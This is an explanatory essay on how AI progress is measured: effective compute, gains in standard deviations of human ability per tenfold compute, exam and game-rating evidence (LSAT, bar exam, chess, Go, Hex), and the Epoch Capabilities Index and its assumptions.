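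Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on fairly easy questions. Newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Combined, the two reduced it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or 0.2 OOMs, well below any of the estimates above. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 400 times less than GPT-2.

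### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

If the value of a new method depends on how much compute a developer has, small experiments like Patel and Han's will miss some of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the most detailed case for this. It removed improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much each contributed. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a total saving of 21.7-fold over an LSTM, the older type of network, but the improvements combined gave 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested techniques, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas Epoch's 2024 study implied about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

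Much of the difference disappeared when they extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, where they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to Transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and amount of text made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger runs, so a developer who adopted the Transformer and then only bought more chips each year would still appear to make algorithmic progress.

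This creates a problem for the definition of effective compute, which depends on a fixed older method. Suppose developers train ever larger models with one modern design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the modern design is always twice as efficient as the Transformer. The choice of older method therefore changes the number of OOMs between the models and the ability gained per OOM, even though the models and their abilities are the same.

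Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions reach 10²³. The benefit of better data may also change with model size in the opposite direction from that of better architecture. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

One example fits the idea that gains are modest for small models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The post attributes about 6-fold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware and, as a guess, 8-fold to better data. Everything except hardware comes to 100-fold, or 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The post also warns of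 double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, and then recovers it with better software, someone may count the recovery as algorithmic progress on top of the extra compute.

The question matters a great deal for takeoff, in which software is supposed to improve without more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. The simulations drew on four estimates of efficiency progress, ranging from 9% a year, for the gains that don't depend on scale, to 3.2-fold a year, for the falling cost of running models. Research kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth.

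### The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. The simplest way to estimate the OOMs between them is to multiply this time by the OOMs gained per year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts the growth of effective compute at tenfold a year, which gives 2.4 OOMs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth at fivefold a year for the training compute of the largest models and two- to sixfold for efficiency. Multiplying that fivefold growth in compute by Epoch's older estimate of threefold for efficiency gives 15-fold a year, or 2.8 OOMs over the 29 months. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model in which the same jump is 10,000-fold, or 4 OOMs.

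If training compute had followed the yearly trend of fivefold growth, GPT-5 would have used about 49 times as much as GPT-4, but it probably used no more than three times as much. If the totals are right, methods and data must have made up the difference. The table shows how fast they would have had to improve and the resulting ability rate, using Altman's comparison of GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. Their ages, 20 and 28, are again only assumptions.

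| Effective compute, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Efficiency gain needed per year | Share of the jump per OOM | Years of human age per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 OOMs | 6.3-fold | 41% | 3.3 |
| 2.8 OOMs | 9.5-fold | 35% | 2.8 |
| 4 OOMs | 29-fold | 25% | 2.0 |

The lowest total requires efficiency to grow about as fast as the sixfold rate that Ho and Denain's team estimated, and the middle total requires a rate close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for all of training. The highest requires a rate usually seen only in catch-up estimates. It could still be right, because reasoning training arrived during these 29 months and may have brought an unusually large gain.

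Capability scores can be used to check the size of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without dates or compute figures for either model. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. At 0.39 points per OOM, the difference of 1.05 points equals 2.7 OOMs, or between 2.3 and 3.8 depending on which LLaMA family is used to estimate the slope. This is reasonable evidence for the size of the jump, but it can't be used to work out how much ability each OOM added, because dividing 1.05 points by 2.7 OOMs just returns the 0.39 used in the calculation. To estimate that, a forecaster has to measure ability on a separate scale.

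Someone who expects six more OOMs from automated research would predict 2.5 more jumps of this size using the first row of the table, but only 1.5 using the last. The gap is smaller if each forecaster counts OOMs consistently, because someone who counts 4 OOMs between GPT-4 and GPT-5 will also count more OOMs in each year of future progress, and the two differences cancel out. The gap remains when a forecaster takes the ability gained per OOM from one source and the speed of research from another.

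### When no amount of compute would be enough

All of these estimates assume that the old method could match the new model with enough compute, which is sometimes false. A model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph, however long its developer trains it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* lists image handling, tool use and long reasoning among the advances that can't really be expressed as efficiency. If no amount of compute would let the old method match the new model, the new model's effective compute has no finite value, and neither does the number of OOMs in the denominator.

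An analysis can show that an old method would never match a new one, even with unlimited compute, only if its equation limits how well the old method can do. In the scaling law from Epoch's 2024 study, a model's loss can never fall below E, the error that remains at any scale. If a new method got below the old method's E, the equation would give no amount of compute at which the old method could match it. The straight line in the Rosetta Stone paper has no such limit, so every score corresponds to some amount of compute, even if a real model trained by the old method would have levelled off long before reaching that score.

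The compute gap between generations also depends on how difficult the task is. A member of the AI Futures Project described a similar case for inference compute, based on METR's tests of long tasks. GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can manage tasks of more than two hours. Extra compute could therefore make up for GPT-4o's weakness on ten-minute tasks, but essentially no amount would be enough on two-hour tasks.

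Readers raised this problem in the comments under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought. Davidson and Houlden had mentioned a new paradigm that might bring massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". This confused one reader, because any gain in capability is by definition a gain in effective compute. The reader suggested that the gain might be infinite, since it was possible that no amount of compute in the old paradigm would match the new one.

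The reply gave a case in which the number stays finite but depends on the paradigm. Suppose each doubling of compute under a new method adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today. Progress that takes ten OOMs of compute today would then take about 3.3 doublings, or one OOM, under the new method. Effective compute for the same systems would therefore rise by ten OOMs if measured by the old method but only one if measured by the new one, and the ability rate would differ tenfold.

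In that exchange, the author instead measured progress in years, with one unit equal to a year of AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2025. This unit is still defined when the old method could never have caught up. But a forecaster who uses it no longer estimates what a tenfold increase in compute adds.

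## Estimates in standard deviations of human ability

Exams that both people and language models take measure ability on a scale that doesn't depend on compute. In work published by Redwood Research in June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that each tenfold increase in compute adds slightly more than 1 standard deviation (SD) of human ability, based partly on such exams and partly on games and other evidence. He used a figure of 1.2 SDs but warned that this "sounds precise" and that the error bars are huge.

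### From percentiles to a rate

Greenblatt first converts each model's percentile into a z-score, which is the number of SDs above or below the average. The 84th percentile becomes 1, for example, and the 16th becomes −1. The rate is then:

SDs per OOM = (newer model's z-score − older model's z-score) ÷ OOMs between the models

The percentiles come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on more than 30 exams and contests. GPT-3.5 couldn't read images, so Greenblatt compared it with a version of GPT-4 that couldn't either. On the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 40th percentile and GPT-4 around the 83rd. Those percentiles correspond to z-scores of −0.25 and 0.95, a gap of 1.2 SDs.

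The number of OOMs between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a guess. Greenblatt took GPT-3.5's compute to be about a tenth of GPT-4's. Its price per token at release was about a twentieth of GPT-4's, which suggests a model roughly ten times smaller that trained for about as long. That is not the most efficient way to use a tenth of the compute, so he put the gap in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs. The table shows his score gap on each of five exams divided by 1 and by 1.5.

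| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile (no images) | Gap (SDs) | SDs per OOM, if 1.5 OOMs | SDs per OOM, if 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and maths | 87th and 70th | 93rd and 89th | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus BC | 0th–7th | 43rd–59th | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

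The GRE is an entrance exam for US graduate schools. Depending on the exam, the estimate ranges from 0.3 to 1.9 SDs per OOM. The average gap is 1.2 SDs, or 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, so Greenblatt estimates "around 1".

The calculus figure is the least certain, because AP exams have only five grades and each covers a wide band of students. GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade and GPT-4 the second highest. The gap is at least 1.3 SDs, the distance from the top of GPT-3.5's band (the 7th percentile) to the bottom of GPT-4's (the 43rd). It has no upper limit, because the lowest grade extends down to the 0th percentile, which on a bell curve is infinitely far below the average.

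Other exams in OpenAI's results would widen the range. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored around the 54th percentile on GRE writing, a gap of zero. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, OpenAI put GPT-3.5 around the 10th percentile and GPT-4 around the 90th, a gap of 2.6 SDs. In the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th or higher, a gap of at least 2.8 SDs.

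The exams avoid one problem with the schoolchild comparison, where post-training may have supplied much of the apparent gain. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions, and it averaged 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more, with the LSAT rising from 67% to 72% and SAT maths falling from 91% to 86%. OpenAI also helped the base model by putting worked examples in the prompt, and it didn't compare the two versions on essays. But GPT-4's ability on multiple-choice exams seems to have come almost entirely from pretraining, which is included in the OOMs.

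### Why 1.2, and what comes with it

The exams and Greenblatt's comparison of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 both suggest about 1 SD per OOM. Greenblatt later explained that his estimate was higher partly because comparisons of brain size with IQ, to which he gives little weight, suggest 2 to 6 SDs per OOM. He also thought that scaling up reinforcement learning alone, as OpenAI had done with o1 and o3, probably added less than scaling it up together with pretraining.

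Greenblatt's other reason is that the 1.2 is for future AI systems that can already do all AI research without people, and he expects each OOM to add more ability at that stage. He wrote that his estimate for models at the level of 2025 would probably be "substantially lower", though he hadn't thought about it much. Forecasters therefore can't use the 1.2 as a measure of how fast models have improved so far.

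The 1.2 SDs also don't include everything an OOM would provide. In Greenblatt's estimate, each OOM also lets a company run three times as many copies of the model, each working 1.25 times as fast, for a total of 3.75 times as much work. He has in mind OOMs gained through better algorithms, some of which make models cheaper or faster without making them more capable. A company could trade some of these benefits for others, and he chose one combination that he thought was achievable. He guessed that a company that put all its effort into ability would gain 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM. This is only slightly more than 1.2 because the company would be giving up savings that it would come across anyway.

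The exam results are not evidence for the extra copies and speed. GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-3.5, so a customer with a fixed budget could run far less of it. The OOM or so of effective compute between the two models raised both ability and running cost, whereas Greenblatt expects future OOMs to raise ability while lowering running cost.

### Ranks instead of standard deviations

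Greenblatt also expresses the gain as a 20-fold improvement in rank per OOM, which is easier to picture. One OOM would take a model from the level of the 1,000th-best software engineer to that of the 50th-best. He suggests the rule only for models already in about the top quarter of a profession. To extend the ranking beyond first place, he imagines several Earths, each with its own professionals. The best engineer on ten Earths would rank ten times higher than the best on one.

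The two units treat the top of the distribution differently. If s is the share of people who are better than the model at the start, and x is the number of OOMs added, then under the rank rule:

share still better = s ÷ 20^x

Each OOM divides the share of people who outperform the model by the same number under one rule, and adds the same number of SDs under the other. On a bell curve, the share of people above a given z-score falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so each further SD removes a larger fraction of the people still ahead of the model. The table applies both rules to a profession of two million people, starting with a model at the 84th percentile.

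| OOMs added | 20-fold better rank per OOM | 1.2 SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000th | 320,000th |
| 1 | 16,000th | 28,000th |
| 2 | 800th | 670th |
| 3 | 40th | 4th |
| 4 | 2nd | Best of 150 Earths |
| 5 | Best of 10 Earths | Best of 390,000 Earths |

The rules nearly agree for the first two OOMs, but after five they differ by a factor of almost 40,000. The exams can't show which is right. The rank rule doesn't apply outside the top quarter, which is where GPT-3.5 scored on nearly all of the five exams, and none of the exams separates the best person in 150 Earths from the best in 390,000.

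Greenblatt thinks SDs are the better unit overall, though ranks may work better near the top of the human range, where he believes AI has historically improved more slowly than the SD rule predicts. Above that range, he thinks the rank rule predicts too little progress, and he gives Go as an example. He guesses that the best Go program developers could build with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs overtook the best human. He is confident that it would beat the best player from a billion Earths.

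At a 20-fold improvement in rank per OOM, three OOMs reach only the best player from 8,000 Earths, which would be much too low, but seven reach the best from 1.3 billion. The example is therefore evidence against the rank rule only if the true distance is less than about seven OOMs, or if the program would also beat the best player from far more than a billion Earths. Greenblatt thinks the second is quite possible, and suspects that no number of Earths might be enough.

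### Who sits the exam

The size of an SD depends on the group being compared. Most SAT takers are high-school students, while GRE takers are applying to graduate school. Greenblatt uses SDs from exams like these to estimate SDs within a profession. He admits that this is messy but thinks other errors matter more.

The choice of comparison group can greatly change the estimate. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) gave the same two models an exam for trainee plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, which put it at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees, and GPT-4 answered 78%, which put it at the 97th. The gap is 3.8 SDs, more than seven times the gap on the SAT. Trainee surgeons have all finished medical school and study the same material, so their scores are probably close together, and a gain of 27 percentage points was enough to overtake nearly all of them.

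The best-known dispute about a reference group concerns the bar exam. OpenAI publicised GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 as being around the 90th percentile, without giving a source for the conversion. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it roughly matched charts from the February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who sit in February are trying again after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Against July candidates, the same score was around the 68th percentile. The researchers who had originally tested GPT-4 rejected that figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

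Martínez ranked GPT-3.5 against the same groups, which makes it possible to recalculate the gap between the models:

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gap (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |
| February candidates | 2nd | 90th | 3.3 |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 2.8 |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 2.4 |
| Candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | Undefined |

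GPT-4 ranks about 1 SD lower among first-time candidates than in OpenAI's figures, but GPT-3.5 ranks lower too, so the gap between them hardly changes. Rounding makes the lowest percentiles unreliable, but the raw scores also give a gap of 2.4 SDs. GPT-3.5 scored 213, 85 points below GPT-4, and Martínez's percentiles for first-time candidates imply an SD of about 35 points.

The correction therefore matters a lot for judging whether GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer, but much less for estimating how much ability each tenfold increase in compute adds. The method fails only when the comparison group is so able that one of the models is at the 0th percentile, which has no z-score. GPT-3.5 was at that percentile among candidates who passed.

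Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result almost exactly, but he questioned the essay marks, which make up half the total, because the original graders had no official rubric or training in grading the exam. Even if their marks were right, GPT-4's essays ranked only around the 42nd percentile among first-time candidates, compared with the 79th for its multiple-choice answers.

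The prompt had a large effect on the score. When Martínez only asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With a tailored prompt that included sample questions and explained answers, it got 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, this raised its score from the 64th percentile to the 87th, or by about 0.8 SDs. At Greenblatt's rate, that gain was equivalent to nearly two-thirds of an OOM. A comparison between two models can easily be off by that much if researchers prompt one more carefully than the other.

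### Ceilings and familiar questions

Some exams are too easy to show a difference between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got the top grade in AP Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology, so their measured gap on these exams is zero, however much better GPT-4 may have been. Greenblatt suspected that GRE verbal has a milder version of this problem, since GPT-4 scored 165 out of 170, or 169 when it could see images.

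*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) shows that the SAT is of little use for measuring progress in later models, because even a far better model than GPT-4o could have scored only a few points higher. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released about a year after GPT-4, scored 91% in reading and writing and 87% in maths, compared with GPT-4's 89% and 88%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4's percentages are scaled scores divided by 800, while GPT-4o's appear to be shares of questions answered correctly. GPT-4o also probably took about as much compute to train as GPT-4, so there was little reason to expect a large improvement.

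Leaving out images also lowers the highest score a model can reach. When a question included a picture, OpenAI gave the text-only models a meaningless file name instead. GPT-4 scored around the 62nd percentile on GRE quantitative without images and the 80th with them. Using the score with images would raise its lead over GPT-3.5 from 1.0 to 1.5 SDs, but part of that increase would come from the ability to read images, which GPT-3.5 didn't have.

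Models may also have seen the questions before. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for 50-character strings from each exam and found matches for 39% of the LSAT questions. Excluding those questions raises GPT-4's estimated LSAT score from the 83rd percentile to the 95th, which would increase its gap over GPT-3.5 from 1.2 to 1.9 SDs. But the remaining questions may have been easier, and OpenAI published no comparable figure for GPT-3.5.

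On most exams, the questions that matched the training data made little difference to GPT-4's score, but the search would have missed questions that appeared there in slightly different words. Martínez points out that a model that has absorbed a huge library is effectively taking an open-book exam, while human candidates rely on memory.

### Compute and strength in chess

Games avoid some of these difficulties. Players have numerical ratings, the ratings have no maximum and so can measure programs that play far better than the best human, and researchers have records of compute going back decades. The usual rating is Elo, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player 200 points ahead should win about 75% of the time.

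Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Over that time, the programs went from novice level to far above the world champion, while their computing power grew by about eight orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. The team behind Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, had expected about 200 points per tenfold increase when planning how much hardware the computer would need to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

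Converting these points into SDs requires the SD of human ratings. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016) describes a German database of more than 130,000 players, including hobby players, whose ratings average 1592 with an SD of 369. By that measure, each OOM of computing power added about 0.66 SDs, roughly half of Greenblatt's estimate.

The number of SDs again depends on the group. For many years, the International Chess Federation's database listed only players of at least master level. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, show that its ratings have a very different average and spread from the German ones. In a narrower group of players, the same 242 points would equal more SDs. Vaci and Bilalić also mention that the Elo scale has a theoretical SD of 200, which would give 1.2 SDs per OOM. This matches Greenblatt's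 figure by coincidence, and German players' actual ratings have an SD almost twice as large.

The chess figure has two further problems as a guide to language models. Older chess programs had no training phase and used their computing power to search through possible moves during play, which is more like inference compute than training compute. The programs' methods also improved over the same decades as the hardware. Thompson and colleagues mention a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. The 242 points therefore probably include some gains from better methods, in which case the gain per OOM of effective compute, which counts both hardware and methods, would be smaller.

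### Training compute in Hex and Go

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) ran a controlled experiment on how training compute affects skill at Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks by having them play against themselves using AlphaZero, a method from Google DeepMind. He varied the size of the networks, the length of training and the size of the board, then had saved versions play each other in about 700 million matches.

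For each board size, he plotted the best rating any network reached with a given amount of compute. The line was flat at first, while the networks played no better than random. It then rose by about 500 Elo points per OOM until play was perfect, when it went flat again. A network with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Larger boards needed more compute, but the slope was the same. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers had found similar straight lines for Connect Four and Pentago.

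These experiments are good evidence that playing strength can rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, at least between random and perfect play. They don't show how many standard deviations of human ability a tenfold increase in compute adds, because Jones compared his networks with each other and with a perfect program, not with a population of human players.

Go does have such a population, and it gave Greenblatt his highest estimate from a game. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go only by playing itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, plots its rating over a three-day training run. Reading the curve by eye, Greenblatt saw the rating climb from about 2,400 at hour 15, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human, to about 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best human. If 100,000 people play Go seriously,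 those two ranks are about 1.9 SDs apart. Training time grew 2.7-fold, or 0.43 OOMs, between those two points, so the program gained more than 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt settled on an estimate of 2 to 4 SDs per OOM.

He had good reason to lower it, because the calculation follows one network through a single training run, whereas the ability rate should compare the best networks a developer could train with different amounts of compute. Each of Jones's networks started at random play, improved quickly and then levelled off. Any network that starts below the line of best results and later reaches it must climb faster than the line. In the AlphaGo Zero run, the rating rose by more than 3,700 Elo points per OOM, over seven times Jones's slope for Hex. Ratings from different games aren't strictly comparable, but using a single run probably explains much of the difference.

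A second version of AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and trained for 40 days. By Greenblatt's reading, it took more compute than the first version to reach the same ratings, which suggests that the result depends heavily on network size. He also believes the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, passed through the human range considerably more slowly than 4 SDs per OOM.

Search also complicates the figure. The final AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move to explore possible continuations. When Silver and colleagues had it play the network's first choice without looking ahead, its rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. Greenblatt thinks the gain without search might be closer to 1 SD per OOM, and he isn't sure whether a language model is more like the version with search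 or the one without. In Hex, Jones found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more compute during play. A rate based only on training compute therefore attributes some of search's contribution to training.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

The longer history of Go also makes 4 SDs per OOM hard to believe. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 but didn't overtake the best player until 2017. Grace gives no figures for compute, but Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 OOMs. At that pace, it would grow by more than 4 OOMs in 30 years.

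The highest chess rating any human has reached, 2882, is about 5.6 SDs above a beginner's rating of 800, using the SD of German players' ratings. If Go players vary about as much, a program that gained 4 SDs per OOM would have needed only 1.4 OOMs to cross the human range. At the pace of chess programs, that would have taken ten years instead of thirty. This calculation is crude, but accounting for better algorithms or the enormous amount of hardware behind AlphaGo would only lower the actual gain per OOM.

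Progress was also slow in other games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that draughts programs took about 38 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that programs playing that video game took about 21 years to go from beginner level to a high professional level.

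Programs passed through the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs. This doesn't necessarily mean that ability grew ten times as fast as in draughts, because the programs probably had a smaller gap to close. An untrained person can already recognise most everyday objects, so training probably improves people's scores by much less than years of practice improve a draughts player.

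## Whether AI ability can be measured in equal units

Comparing progress in draughts and image recognition fairly would require a common unit of ability. Forecasters who assume a constant ability rate need equal units even within a single series of models, to tell whether ability rose as much from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Some scales allow more comparisons than others. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the runner in second place may have finished one second or ten minutes behind the winner. On an interval scale, one unit is the same amount everywhere, so the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, so a 4-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a 2-kilogram one. Calculating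 how much ability each tenfold increase in compute adds requires at least an interval scale, because it means subtracting one model's ability from another's. Calling a model "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale.

Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, that AI ability has "no good y-axis" because no existing measure has equal units of ability. Lewis sees two possible problems with a measure: the number may not be proportional to the thing tested, and the thing tested may not be proportional to what people care about. Sprint times avoid the first problem, since someone who halves their time over 100 metres is running twice as fast. But a football manager can't rate players by sprint times, because speed is only loosely related to being good at football.

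### Raw benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the simplest measure of a model's ability is the percentage it gets right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to Understanding AI. With Aschenbrenner's compute figures, that comes to about 6 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 11 to 17 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4.1, released two years after GPT-4, scored 90.2%, less than 4 points higher.

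A forecaster who relied on MMLU would conclude that the return on compute roughly doubled or tripled and that progress then almost stopped. The limits of the test explain at least part of both changes. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-2 scored close to that, so a much worse model would have scored nearly the same. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the ceiling near 93%.

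Even far from the floor and ceiling, a percentage point may not always be worth the same amount. Lewis gives two examples. An autopilot that makes the right adjustment 99% of the time is still useless, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would already change the world, and raising its success rate would matter less.

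### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with floors and ceilings by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It adapts item response theory, a method that designers of human exams use to estimate how able each candidate is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, with this formula:

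score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores climb as capability increases.

Solving the formula for C − D converts a score into a capability gap. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 27% means C is 1 unit below D, 50% means they are equal, and 88% means C is 2 units above D. A model that scores 88% is therefore 3 units more capable than one that scores 27%. If the slope were 2, the same scores would mean a gap of only 1.5 units, because the benchmark would cover a narrower range of ability.

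Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale and about 150 on the public version of the index, which uses a different zero and unit. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores are the same on both scales, just as the relative sizes of temperature differences are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

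The choice of curve makes a difference. The next table shows how much capability the same score improvements on a single benchmark represent under three assumptions: the ECI's curve, another S-shaped curve based on the bell curve, and a straight line. In each column, the gain from 50% to 73% counts as one unit.

| Improvement in score | ECI's curve | Bell-curve version | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
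| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The last four points count for more than the first 23 on the ECI's curve, but for about a sixth as much on a straight line. The test results are identical in every column, so the size of a unit depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall trend, which looks much the same when he replaces each model's score with its rank. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Suppose scores on a new benchmark jump from 10% to 90% within a year. Models may have improved enormously, or the benchmark may cover only a narrow range of ability. The ECI can distinguish these cases only because it assumes that the curves differ in position and steepness but not in shape. Without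 that assumption, the data show which models are more able but not by how much.

Benchmark designers also write tests to separate the current leading models from each other, so the tests change as the models do. Lewis found that benchmarks published since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and suspects that this contributed to the apparent acceleration of AI progress that year.

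A stricter version of item response theory, in which every question has the same slope, would avoid part of the problem. One extra unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by the same amount on every question. Elo ratings in chess work this way, since a 200-point lead gives the same expected result between two beginners as between two masters. But researchers would have to throw out many benchmarks to use this version, and the scale would still measure success at answering test questions, where someone with twice the odds of solving a maths problem isn't necessarily twice as good at maths.

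### The parallel with IQ

Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number summarises their results reasonably well. The same is true of language models, although a single number can hide very uneven skills.

Traditional IQ tests rank people by total score, convert the ranks into positions on a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The step from 85 to 100 therefore equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition, and no discovery about the human mind could show that one step is larger than the other.

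This also applies to the standard deviations in which Greenblatt measures ability. He converted GPT-4's rank on the LSAT, the 83rd percentile, into 0.95 SDs by assuming a bell curve, and a different assumption would have changed the distances between the same ranks. Education researchers have a related problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. Children's yearly gains can appear to shrink or grow as they get older, depending on how researchers combine the tests.

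### Epoch's case for the index

Ho and colleagues defend the index mostly on the grounds that it works. They don't claim to have discovered the true units of ability, and they admit that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. They chose an S-shaped curve because it was the simplest that fitted their expectation that scores should rise roughly in proportion to ability in the middle of a test's range and level off at both ends.

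The ranking from Ho and colleagues' calculation matches the impressions of people who use the models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values account for 81% of the variation between models. They also account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. The top model's score has risen by about 0.55 points a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend is roughly a straight line apart from faster progress since 2024, even though the calculation uses no dates.

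Ho and colleagues suggest the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a more familiar unit. On this scale, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini is about half a jump above GPT-4. But they warn that people's sense of such a jump is vague and may reflect a model's speed or price as well as its ability.

All this makes the index useful for prediction. A forecaster can combine 0.39 points per OOM with the formula above to estimate how a larger model would score on a benchmark that today's models find hard. But all this is weaker evidence that each point represents the same amount of ability, because someone could stretch the top half of the scale and adjust the assumed curves to compensate without changing any predicted benchmark score. The trend over time would no longer be straight, but that wouldn't rule out the stretched scale, because nobody knows whether ability itself has grown in a straight line.

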